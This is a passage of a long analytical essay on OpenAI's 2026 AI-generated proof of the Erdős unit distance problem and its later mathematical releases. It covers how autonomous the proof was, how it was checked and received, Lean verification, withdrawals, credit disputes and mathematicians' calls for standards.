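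### Whether the model recalled the proof

If nobody had published the proof, the model can't have recalled all of it, but it could have looked up parts. In OpenAI's podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, three of the company's researchers say the model could browse the web and run code. One of its first steps was to look up "unit" in the Cambridge Dictionary. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought probably shows that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, but the model could have learned their methods in training or during the run.

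The abridged chain of thought is consistent with a model working the problem out. At one point the model reasons that the best arrangements might involve algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that this might be a source of counterexamples. It concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar says the model went through many ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, then worked methodically. This evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had released the full text.

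### What "autonomous" covers

A result is autonomous only if people supplied none of the mathematical ideas behind it, so the proof for Problem 848 did not qualify. According to OpenAI's paper on the unit distance proof, an AI wrote the statement of the problem and the internal model answered it. People began to study the answer only after an AI grading system had reported high confidence that it was correct. The prompt called for either a proof or a disproof, without hinting at which was right, and did not mention number fields. Its instruction that partial progress would not count may have kept the model from stopping at a smaller result, but that instruction is not a mathematical idea.

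If OpenAI's account is accurate, the proof was autonomous. The later editing with Codex doesn't change this, because the original answer already contains the whole argument. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* reproduces an email in which the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that mathematicians had found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and extracted the key parts. The answer that OpenAI printed contradicts Newport's account.

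Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the proof "in one shot", meaning in a single response. They do not say that OpenAI tried only once. Lijie Chen, one of the researchers on the OpenAI podcast, recalls testing two different internal models with a colleague, Hongxun Wu, and says that both researchers saw correct solutions.

People also decided what to work on. Wu says the team did not really choose this problem but used "a selected subset of Erdős problems". Somebody had to select that subset, from a list that Bloom had spent three years collecting and rewording. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trawling through whole lists of problems, whereas a human mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. The model therefore solved the problem autonomously, but the research as a whole was not autonomous.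 Because people also checked the proof, simplified it and worked out an explicit exponent, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* calls the result a collaboration between humans and AI, while accepting that the AI found the proof on its own.

### The missing denominator

The day after the announcement, Marcus complained that "we have a numerator but not a denominator", because OpenAI had not said how many prompts it tried or how many failed. The missing numbers are how many attempts OpenAI made at this problem and how many other problems were in the collection.

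After verifying the proof, OpenAI ran a follow-up test that is relevant to the number of attempts. The success rate rose with test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. The researchers said on the OpenAI podcast that the rate was close to 50 per cent with the most compute, and Understanding AI also reads the company's chart as showing that the model solved the problem only half the time. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, compares this increase with what repeated sampling would achieve and finds that longer reasoning raises the success rate more than extra attempts do.

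At a 50 per cent success rate, four independent attempts would include at least one success about 94 per cent of the time, so the proof was not an unrepeatable fluke. The test results appeared in the announcement itself, so OpenAI must have run the tests before the proof was public, when the model could not have found it online. The curve is also mild evidence against recall, since a model that had memorised the proof would presumably not need so much computing to produce it.

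The 50 per cent figure doesn't show how much computing the original run used or how many attempts came before it. Rybin estimates that a single successful run cost at most $100. This assumes that the full chain of thought was 20 times longer than the published version of about 120 pages, or at most two million tokens (word fragments), at $50 per million. At the $270 per million that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5 Pro, the estimate would be $540. Both estimates depend on a guess about how much OpenAI cut from the text, and neither includes failed runs.

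OpenAI's tests also provide no information about the rest of the collection, because the company measured the success rate on a problem that it already knew its model could solve. The model might have solved a fifth of the others, or none. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4 per cent of minor open problems in one attempt, and thinks this mostly means that it can solve about one such problem in 250 rather than that it has a small chance on each. If OpenAI's internal model was similarly uneven, its success on unit distances would be little evidence of how it would do on the next famous problem. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported the results for all 700 problems in its December trial, including the failures.

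A success rate also doesn't show how many failed attempts ended in an acknowledged failure and how many in a false proof, which is what Wood wanted to know. OpenAI gives no error rate for its AI grader either. One of the researchers on the OpenAI podcast recalls that Sawhney first called the proof definitely wrong and later gave it a 50 per cent chance, so Sawhney evidently didn't trust the grader's verdict. Marcus's objection is therefore a good reason not to infer too much about the model's general ability, but it does not affect whether the theorem is new or true.

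### A similar approach from a Gemini-based system

*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google system, Colosseum, reached the central structure of the proof without internet access. Colosseum has a model propose many strategies in parallel, looks for flaws in each, and combines the proposals and criticisms into a new strategy. After OpenAI's announcement, the team ran it on the unit distance problem using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over 15 rounds of exploration it developed an approach based on towers of number fields, and it produced a 22-page draft. The paper describes the draft as "pursuing" an explicit exponent above 1, which is weaker than saying it proves one.

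If the system worked independently, this supports Wood's view that the proof was within reach of anyone who combined the existing literature in the right way. With the internet turned off, the model could not search for the answer, but the answer could still have been in its training data. Lin and colleagues do not say when Gemini's training data ended. However, Rybin discussed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a current model on 29 May, nine days after the announcement. Companies train and test a model before they release it, so the training data almost certainly did not contain the proof, unless Google later updated the model under the same name.

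The problem statement is a more likely source of help. The draft's title refers to a lower bound for "C₈₄", the label that the online record *Erdős unit distance exponent* uses for the best possible exponent. That page, which dates from after the disproof, states that the conjecture is false and that the construction uses number fields of large degree and a Golod–Shafarevich argument. Whoever set up the run may have taken the problem from there. Including the page's list of known bounds would have given the system the main idea, and even asking only for a lower bound above 1 would have given it Gowers's first hint.

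Lin and colleagues do not print the problem statement, so this remains a suspicion. Some evidence also suggests that the system did not simply copy the known proof. The draft's title refers to "mixed-signature" towers, whose fields have both real and complex versions, while OpenAI's model used towers of fields whose versions are all real.

OpenAI's publicly available model GPT-5.5 also disproved the conjecture soon after the announcement. Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, had given it what Understanding AI calls a small hint.

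## How the October episode affected the reception in May 2026

OpenAI announced the unit distance result seven months after Weil's post about ten Erdős problems, and several journalists connected the two. Some also suggested that the earlier claim made people more doubtful of the new one, or that OpenAI had learned from its mistake. There is very little evidence that the October episode made mathematicians more sceptical, and only indirect evidence that it changed how OpenAI checked its results.

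### What journalists recalled

Two days after the announcement, Shein (2026) wrote in eWeek, in *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, that the earlier criticism made this "a test of the company’s credibility". Shein recounted the October episode and inferred from the mathematicians' comments that OpenAI seemed to have "learned a lesson". Smithsonian magazine also described the deleted post and Bloom's reply, then wrote that this time OpenAI "appears to have been more careful".

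MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* drew the strongest link to the October episode. It stated as fact that the announcement had arrived "under heavier scrutiny" than OpenAI's earlier claims, and its subheading connected the outside validation with "earlier missteps". But the article names nobody who checked the proof more closely because of October. The comparison is also doubtful, since the article reports that critics publicly challenged Weil's claim and that the post eventually disappeared.

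The same article ends by describing the outside comments as an acknowledgment that credibility in mathematics depends more on peer review than on demonstration. Nearly the reverse is true. A published proof is a demonstration, and anyone with the right training can check it without trusting the reviewers. The reviewers' names mainly help people who can't follow the argument, including most people who read about it in the news.

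Scientific American's May article did not mention the October claim. The magazine's reporter, Joseph Howlett, had also left it out in February, when *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) described how Sawhney and Sellke had used ChatGPT to find lost solutions but did not mention Weil. The May article was still cautious, noting that OpenAI had solicited the mathematicians' commentary and that outsiders had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning. A reporter evidently did not need the October episode as a reason to be careful.

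Quanta Magazine later published a long history of AI and the Erdős problems that also omits Weil's post, although it describes Barreto's mistaken claim about Problem 333 in some detail.

Marcus had devoted a whole post to the episode in October. The day after the May announcement, he called the new result "Clearly impressive" and then argued for scepticism because OpenAI had not said how it trained the model, what the model cost to run or how many attempts had failed. His is the most telling omission, because he did not cite the October episode even though it would have supported his argument.

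Weil had credited GPT-5 with proofs that people had published years before. Some of the coverage in May made the opposite mistake, crediting people with the model's work. Shein wrote of "the mathematicians’ disproof", and Smithsonian magazine's headline credits mathematicians with using AI to find the solution, though its article explains that OpenAI's model found it.

### Bloom's change from critic to co-author

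OpenAI quotes Bloom twice at length in its announcement but does not mention there that he had called its vice president's post a dramatic misrepresentation. Shein, Smithsonian magazine and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East all included that background, as did *AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture*, a summary on the forum Lemmy that draws partly on the Guardian's report.

Bloom's agreement is useful evidence for readers who cannot judge the proof. He had publicly contradicted OpenAI once, and would presumably have done so again if he had found the proof wrong or known of an earlier one. His agreement is therefore stronger evidence than agreement from someone who had only ever praised the company.

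However, in May he applied much the same test as in October, asking what people now knew that they had not known before, and his answer changed because the facts were different. It is therefore misleading to describe him as a critic whom OpenAI won over. In October he had objected to a false statement about ten problems, but he had not disputed the solutions, and he had praised GPT-5's ability to find them.

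His endorsement is also strongest as evidence that the problem had been open. Litt and the other specialists are better authorities on the number theory, but journalists could not present them as former critics of OpenAI.

Cal Newport, in the email that Marcus reproduced, credited Bloom with having "reviewed the full model output", but Scientific American reported that no outsider had seen the original output. Newport's version would mean that a known critic had inspected OpenAI's records and could vouch for how the model had reached its answer, when Bloom could vouch only for the mathematics.

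Bloom's involvement does not show that OpenAI was responding to the October episode either. He maintains the list that the problem came from, and his April post on the top ten Erdős problems included it, so he had publicly judged it important before there was an AI result to assess. He would have been an obvious person to ask even if Weil had never posted. The October episode may have made it harder to leave him out, since reporters were likely to call him anyway, but this is a guess about OpenAI's motives.

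### Whether mathematicians were more sceptical

The nine-author companion paper does not mention the October claim. Politeness alone does not explain the omission, because Wood and Wang criticise OpenAI there on other grounds. Gowers (2026) stressed how well known the problem was and how many mathematicians had tried it in *AI solves the Erdős unit distance problem*, a post on X on the day of the announcement. *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, a column for the Mathematical Association of America, also accepted the result and remarked that a graduate student who had done the same "would now be a celebrity".

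Mathematicians had become wary of claims about AI by May 2026, but for many reasons. In February, Litt told Howlett that every individual result had been "vastly overhyped by certain corners of the Internet". Howlett reported that AI had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October. Most of that help was a kind of literature search, though in at least two cases a model had constructed an original proof with little human input. Anyone who knew those figures would have suspected that the next announcement was another old result, even if they didn't know about Weil's October claim.

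Litt's opinion changed with the evidence. Understanding AI quotes his comment in May that the unit distance disproof was the first result an AI had produced autonomously "that I find exciting in itself". The results claimed in October had not been new, and Litt was now applying a higher standard, whether the mathematics was interesting.

Some mathematicians who accepted the proof were also sceptical about the May result. A reader of Marcus's newsletter, writing as a mathematician, said that many colleagues thought the solution was about as difficult as earlier AI solutions to less famous Erdős problems. On this view, the problem's fame explained the excitement. One anonymous comment is weak evidence of what mathematicians in general think, but the complaint is specific and unrelated to the October episode.

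The Leiden Declaration, published on 2 June, comes closer. It warns, according to Smithsonian magazine, about flashy headlines for results that have not yet gone through the usual academic vetting. This describes the October claim well, but it also describes the May proof, which OpenAI announced without waiting for a journal, and many other AI announcements from the months between.

Doubts inside OpenAI are better documented. On the company's podcast about the proof, its researchers recall that their mathematician colleagues at first said the result could not be true because the problem was a major open one. Alexander Wei, who works on the reasoning team, expected someone to find a bug. He says researchers quickly learn that a result that looks too good to be true usually comes from an error, but he came to think this might be the one time in a hundred when it didn't. Sawhney and Sellke,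 the colleagues who first examined the proof, had run the October searches and so had more reason than most to remember how those ended, but nobody on the podcast mentions October.

### New solutions between October and May

By May, mathematicians had seen OpenAI's models solve Erdős problems that really were open. People outside the company had obtained two of the best-known solutions.

On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers are divisible by others. Ten days earlier, they had announced an old answer to Problem 333 as new. This time nobody could point to a paper that already contained the solution. Barreto used Harmonic's system Aristotle to confirm the logic, and Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer active on Bloom's site, had ChatGPT write up the formal version. Problem 728 was not famous, but the solution showed that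 a model available to any paying customer could solve an open Erdős problem, as Weil had wrongly claimed GPT-5 had done.

Problem 1196, which Price solved in April, was harder to dismiss. It concerns primitive sets, in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each primitive set of numbers above 1 a score, the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a. The set of all primes scores about 1.64, and in 2022 Jared Duker Lichtman proved Erdős's conjecture that no primitive set scores higher. Problem 1196 is Erdős's further guess that the upper limit on the score falls to 1 as the set's smallest member grows. Lichtman had tried to prove this too but got stuck.

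According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price gave the question to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, without knowing its history. Everyone who had worked on it before had begun with the same standard sequence of moves. The model instead used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had applied to this kind of question. Tao said that earlier researchers had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem was perhaps easier than people had expected. Lichtman described the raw proof as quite poor, so an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it, and in May they co-authored a paper on the problem with Price and Barreto.

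In both Problem 1196 and the unit distance problem, specialists had shared an assumption that misled them, and a model brought in a known tool from elsewhere. Anyone who had followed Problem 1196 therefore had less reason to think that OpenAI's new claim must be a misunderstanding. Also in May, a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

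These solutions also meant that by May OpenAI could not accurately claim the first AI solution to an open Erdős problem. The company instead wrote that its disproof was the first time an AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem "central to a subfield of mathematics". That claim is much narrower than Weil's, and the intervening results are enough to explain why.

Even with this record, the May claim was surprising. According to Smithsonian magazine, Bubeck told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of such a discovery would have been laughable even "a month ago". In his February article, Howlett had written that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems in mathematics.

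### First Proof

OpenAI also had to correct a mathematical claim in February. On 5 February, eleven mathematicians launched a challenge called First Proof. They set ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave AI systems about a week to solve them without human mathematical help. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI*, attributes the challenge to frustration with AI companies that claimed mathematical results without being transparent about them. The October episode may have added to that frustration, which was directed at the industry as a whole.

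The organisers had tested the problems on existing models, which produced confident proofs of all ten. Only the ninth and tenth were correct, and a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. An archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the Fields medallist who had set the first problem, contained a sketch of a solution to it. Even mathematicians who deliberately chose unpublished problems had trouble making sure that the answers were not already available.

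OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at midnight Pacific time on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of them had "a high chance of being correct". Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more, with several other attempts still under review. OpenAI had initially thought its solution to the second problem was likely correct but now believed it was wrong.

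OpenAI also described how people had helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, passed work between it and ChatGPT, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* called such human input "strictly against the rules of the project".

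For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves instead of relying on companies to run their own tests, and recruited 30 expert mathematicians to help assess the answers (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). On 12 June, three weeks after the unit distance announcement, Castelvecchi reported in Nature that the best system had scored 6 out of 10 (*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, 2026).

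First Proof weakens the view that OpenAI had learned its lesson in October, because a senior figure at the company again made a public claim about mathematics before outside experts had finished assessing it, and part of the claim was wrong. Pachocki's wording was still more careful than Weil's because it allowed for error, and OpenAI published a correction with reasons, whereas Weil and Bubeck had deleted their posts.

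The deadline partly excuses OpenAI. The organisers published their solutions on 14 February, so attempts that appeared two weeks later could have drawn on them. OpenAI could not have met the deadline and had its answers reviewed as thoroughly as the unit distance proof. But it could have posted the answers without estimating how many were right.

The May announcement also addresses the complaints from February more directly than those from October. In February people asked whether the proofs were correct and how much humans had contributed. In May OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof, printed the model's original prompt and answer, and stressed that nobody had built special search procedures for the problem. In October the complaint was that the solutions were old. The companion paper covers the problem's history, but papers of this kind normally do. If embarrassment did make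 OpenAI more careful, First Proof is at least as likely a cause as the October episode, and it was more recent.

### Why OpenAI had the proof checked

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have said publicly that the October episode changed how the company checks mathematical results. Bubeck had a good opportunity to do so on OpenAI's podcast, in the episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, when the host asked whether researchers needed new ways to talk about discoveries like these. He replied that social media was a great place to explain the progress, then called his own October post "infamous", because people had taken it to mean that the ten solutions were new. He mentioned a feud with Demis Hassabis over how to describe such results, but no change in procedure.

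OpenAI published the episode on 28 April, about nine days before it obtained the unit distance proof and had to decide how to handle it. In the episode, the head of the company's mathematical work still presented the October claim mainly as a misunderstanding by readers. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, a report on the episode, calls his tweet "misleading".

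Bubeck treated later events as a kind of vindication. He said that OpenAI's models had produced more than ten completely new solutions that were "publishable in top journals in combinatorics". That figure looks high. Epoch AI reports Bloom's estimate that, before its benchmark appeared, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the calibre he selected for it, a count that includes results from after April. Bloom's standard was somewhat higher, because he also wanted problems that interested many people in the field, so the two figures do not strictly contradict each other. Still, Bubeck's remark does not suggest that the October episode had made him cautious about numbers.

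The closest thing to an admission came a week after the October posts, when Bubeck wrote in a published explanation that a more serious tone was now needed. The November report's phrase about locating previously published solutions suggests that he and his colleagues meant it. This is reasonable evidence that the October episode affected how OpenAI's researchers worded their claims, but it does not show that the episode led them to seek outside review.

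They had other reasons to do that with the unit distance proof, including the fame of the problem. A false claim to have settled it would have been far more embarrassing than one about an obscure entry on Bloom's list, and specialists would have read the proof closely at once. Wei's account of waiting for the bug and Sawhney and Sellke's first reaction both fit this explanation.

Unlike the October claim, the May claim rested on a new proof, and that proof used mathematics that OpenAI's own team could not assess with confidence. Wei called it "well above my own mathematical pay grade". Sawhney and Sellke spent a day on it without finding a mistake, which made them more hopeful, but they did not know the subject well enough for this to count as checking the proof. They needed someone who knew class field towers, so they asked Litt.

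Weil and Bubeck had posted on their personal accounts in October, whereas OpenAI published the May announcement on its website under its own name. More people normally read an official announcement before it goes out, and the November report, also an official publication, had been careful too. Weil had also left the company by 22 May, when Shein called him a former vice president. Neither Shein nor MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives the date he left or connects his departure with the October episode.

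The October episode could still have had an effect alongside all this. OpenAI needed only a specialist to tell it whether the proof was right, and Litt had quickly convinced himself that it was. Having nine mathematicians publish signed comments, some of them critical, went beyond that. The ridicule over the October claim would have given OpenAI a strong motive to arrange the comments, but so would having a famous result to promote, because a Fields medallist's praise is good publicity for any company.

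The explanations do lead to different predictions about less famous results. If OpenAI learned from October to have its mathematical claims reviewed before announcing them, it should have done the same for later, more obscure proofs. If the fame of the unit distance problem was the main reason for the checking, the checking should have become lighter as the problems became less well known and more numerous.

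## Whether the same checking was kept up for later results

OpenAI published four more sets of mathematical results between July and October 2026, and none appears to have come with a paper like the one the nine mathematicians wrote in May. One was its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is far more famous than the unit distance conjecture, so fame alone can't explain why OpenAI arranged so much outside review in May. Much of the difference is probably due to Lean, since nobody had a computer-checked proof in May, but by August OpenAI's model was writing its own.

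| Release | What OpenAI published | Checking before release |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover conjecture, 10 July | A three-page proof and the prompt | OpenAI's paper names no outside checkers |
| Ten results by the model Astra, 1 August | Manuscripts, Lean proofs and the model's accounts of its reasoning | Lean and OpenAI's own staff |
| Navier–Stokes problem, 8 September | A proof by about 10,000 AI agents | Lean |
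| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | Work on 372 problems, with no formal proof for some results | Varied from result to result |

### A three-page proof in July

The cycle double cover conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Each edge of a cube belongs to two faces, so the outlines of the faces cover every edge exactly twice. The conjecture says that every graph has a collection of loops that covers every line exactly twice, as long as no single line is the only connection between two parts of the graph.

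OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is much easier to check than the unit distance proof. The proof only needs to consider graphs in which three lines meet at every point. A theorem from the 1970s shows that each line can be given a label of three binary digits, not all zero, so that at any point an even number of the three labels have a 1 in each position. The proof replaces each label with a pair of three-digit binary strings, chosen so that each of the eight possible strings appears on either none or two of the lines at any point. The lines that carry a given string then form closed loops, and since every line carries two strings, these loops cover it twice. The main difficulty is making the choices at the two ends of each line agree, which the proof does with elementary linear algebra.

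A graph theorist could probably check all this in an afternoon, so OpenAI had less need of a specialist like Litt. A short argument from old theorems is also the kind most likely to have a forgotten predecessor, but here that is improbable. Noga Alon told Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that the conjecture was well known and had received considerable attention over the years. In the same article, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested why people had missed the proof: experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. (The article's statement that eight loops always suffice is slightly wrong, because the lines carrying one string can form several separate loops.)

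Alon was one of the nine reviewers in May, but this time he commented to a reporter after publication. Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations, according to The Decoder. The version on OpenAI's website cites ten works, so he may have read an earlier version or thought important sources were missing.

OpenAI timed the proof to the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that found it, and published the prompt. Customers could try to repeat the result, which they couldn't do in May because that model was internal. OpenAI told the model to use up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up, though it needed just under one hour. OpenAI also told it to assume that "a complete affirmative proof exists", whereas the May prompt had left open whether the answer was a proof or a disproof. Telling a model that a proof exists may keep it working, but may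 also make it more likely to present a false one, so outside checking matters more with a prompt like this.

### Ten results in August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results on subjects from sphere packing to quantum games, including solutions to Erdős Problems 146, 180 and 183. An internal version of Astra produced the arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI wrote that it took responsibility for their correctness, and it named no outside reviewers.

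This was in one respect better evidence of correctness than what OpenAI had offered on 20 May, when a complete Lean proof was still five weeks away. But readers had only OpenAI's word that the problems were long-standing and of substantial interest to specialists. The company said it hoped mathematicians would "place them in context". The companion paper had already done this for the May result when it was made public.

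OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its prices for Sol. Its wording suggests that this is the total for all ten, and the estimate excludes any problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI called the ten results a "selection" but did not say how many problems it had tried.

### One week in September

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with some small part of the fluid in theory reaching infinite speed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI began work on 1 September, ran its agents for 88 hours and announced a solution on 8 September. This left at most about four days for checking and writing up, compared with about two weeks in May for a proof less than three pages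 long.

OpenAI verified the agents' work in Lean, which makes the speed much less worrying for correctness. Outside mathematicians seem to have had little part in the checking. OpenAI had told Gowers about the unit distance proof before it was public. He called the new result a big moment symbolically but said he had not yet read the paper.

### The October release and its withdrawals

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 preprints by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI had therefore supplied the kind of denominator that Marcus found lacking in May. The reported progress covers about 9 per cent of the problems the model tried. The share it fully solved must be lower, because the 372 include partial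 results.

Some of the results had no computer-checked proof, so checking them depended on ordinary reading. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned in the accompanying notes that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes and that the degree of verification varied.

The May procedure could hardly have worked at this scale. Nine reviewers for each of 372 problems would have meant more than 3,300 signed opinions, many from the few people who know a given subject well. OpenAI published all the papers at once with a warning and left much of the checking to readers. It could have released them more slowly, or held back those without Lean proofs until somebody had read them.

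Less than a day later, the company withdrew three papers, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. The argument presumably had no complete Lean proof, since such a proof could not have contained the error. One withdrawn paper has the date 18 September in its file name. If OpenAI obtained the paper that day, it had the paper for longer before releasing it than it had the unit distance proof before announcing that result, and still missed the mistake.

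OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, including by repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised by how the error had spread and suspected that people would find more. Three withdrawals among 722 papers is about 0.4 per cent, but a count made after one day is a poor guide to how many errors remain.

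The fault corrected in October 2025 was of a different kind. Weil had misdescribed correct papers, so people could see the problem without checking any algebra. In October 2026 OpenAI's description was fairly cautious, but one of the arguments was wrong, and finding the wrong sign meant checking the mathematics. A literature search would have prevented only Weil's error, and checking the proof in Lean would have caught only the wrong sign.

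OpenAI also handled the later correction better. Weil and Bubeck deleted their posts, so readers now depend on copies and news reports for what they wrote. The three withdrawn papers have notices explaining the gap, and OpenAI keeps a public history of the changes, so a mathematician who had already used one of the papers can find out what went wrong.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves open

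When Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms of mathematics. Other people can confirm this without trusting OpenAI, as Li and Su (2026) did in *Every n points in the plane contain (m_1 + o(1))n points*. Their paper, dated four days after the release, is about Erdős Problem 1070, which asks how many points one can always choose from n points in the plane without any two being exactly one unit apart. It uses a theorem from the October preprint that proves five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colours.

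Li and Su copied 70 of OpenAI's Lean files and compiled them from source instead of relying on stored results. They then had Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each proof step, recheck those files along with their own. They also confirmed that the theorem they borrowed uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Claude produced their write-up and Lean code, but this does not affect the check, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

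People still have to decide whether the formal statement is the one they meant. Li and Su state their answer in terms of density, the share of the plane that a set fills. Mathematicians can measure density with growing squares or discs, and can let the size take any value or only whole numbers. The Lean proof covers two of the four combinations, and a written argument in the paper covers the other two. In a newsletter about the July proof, Spencer writes that machine checking shrinks the job from "check every step" to "check the fine print". Such details can be decisive, as the wording of Problem 124 was.

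A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a theorem is new. Someone could in principle write Lean proofs of all ten solutions from October 2025, but Weil's claim that GPT-5 had solved unsolved problems would still be false.

A valid proof also doesn't show who deserves credit for it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on Navier–Stokes before OpenAI started, and had made significant unpublished progress. They had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI employees whether the model had seen or been trained on this work. They told him the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was not accusing anyone.

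OpenAI says that it took up the problem after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It first said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. This denial is much firmer, but it covers only those two months. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as a question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work. Records of the training data could help answer that question, but the Lean proof cannot, because it would be valid whichever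 account is right.

### What mathematicians asked of the companies

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* appeared on 2 June, 13 days after the unit distance announcement, though its working group had been drafting it for months. It objects to companies announcing results in press releases or blog posts, often without a research paper or the information scientists need to evaluate them. It asks collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of one another. These include disclosing tools and computing resources, actively trying to find and credit earlier work, and publishing in peer-reviewed venues. It says blog posts may support peer-reviewed publication but not replace it.

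The May procedure meets only some of these standards. OpenAI published a full proof that anyone could verify, and the companion paper made a serious effort to credit earlier work. But the company did not say how much computing the original run used, and it announced the result without waiting for a journal. Ursula Martin, a member of the Leiden working group, also complained in an interview quoted by New Savanna (2026) that "we are not told about the model's failures". The later releases were worse on outside review but better on disclosure, with a public prompt in July, a cost estimate in August and the number of problems tried in October.

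OpenAI's position on authorship directly conflicts with the declaration, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans. OpenAI signed the unit distance paper as a company, and in August it argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how it was obtained. This is a reasonable objection to naming someone who contributed no ideas. But under the declaration, identifiable people should also answer for errors and missing citations, and OpenAI could name those people without saying that they discovered the proof.

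On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists issued a statement that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. The medallists complain that companies often announce solutions "in a rush", without time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite relevant work. They call on companies to address these problems urgently but set no detailed rules.

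The May procedure does fairly well on this complaint. The nine mathematicians simplified the argument, explained which steps were new and traced the others to earlier papers, all before the announcement. Their work would not satisfy the medallists' broader objection to companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark at all, because OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems.

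Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists in one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that standards of understanding and proof have always changed, and that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI system's output, as it does with some human proofs. This is a fair point about the future of mathematics, but it gives no reason to announce a result before anyone has begun to interpret it. In May that work delayed OpenAI by only about two weeks.

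According to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), OpenAI's response to the statement led to the creation of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. The company had approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board, and they agreed with OpenAI to set up an independent group instead. Its nine unpaid members include Gowers and Wood, who both reviewed the unit distance proof. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) reports that the group plans to publish its recommendations.

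The group announced itself on 21 September. The same day, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* said that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 open problems. AGMAI described its immediate task as advising OpenAI on how to release a large number of results, presumably those that appeared on 6 October. This gave outside mathematicians a say in how the company presents its work, which they had not had in October 2025. But the group has no power over OpenAI's decisions, and its stated task did not include refereeing the proofs.
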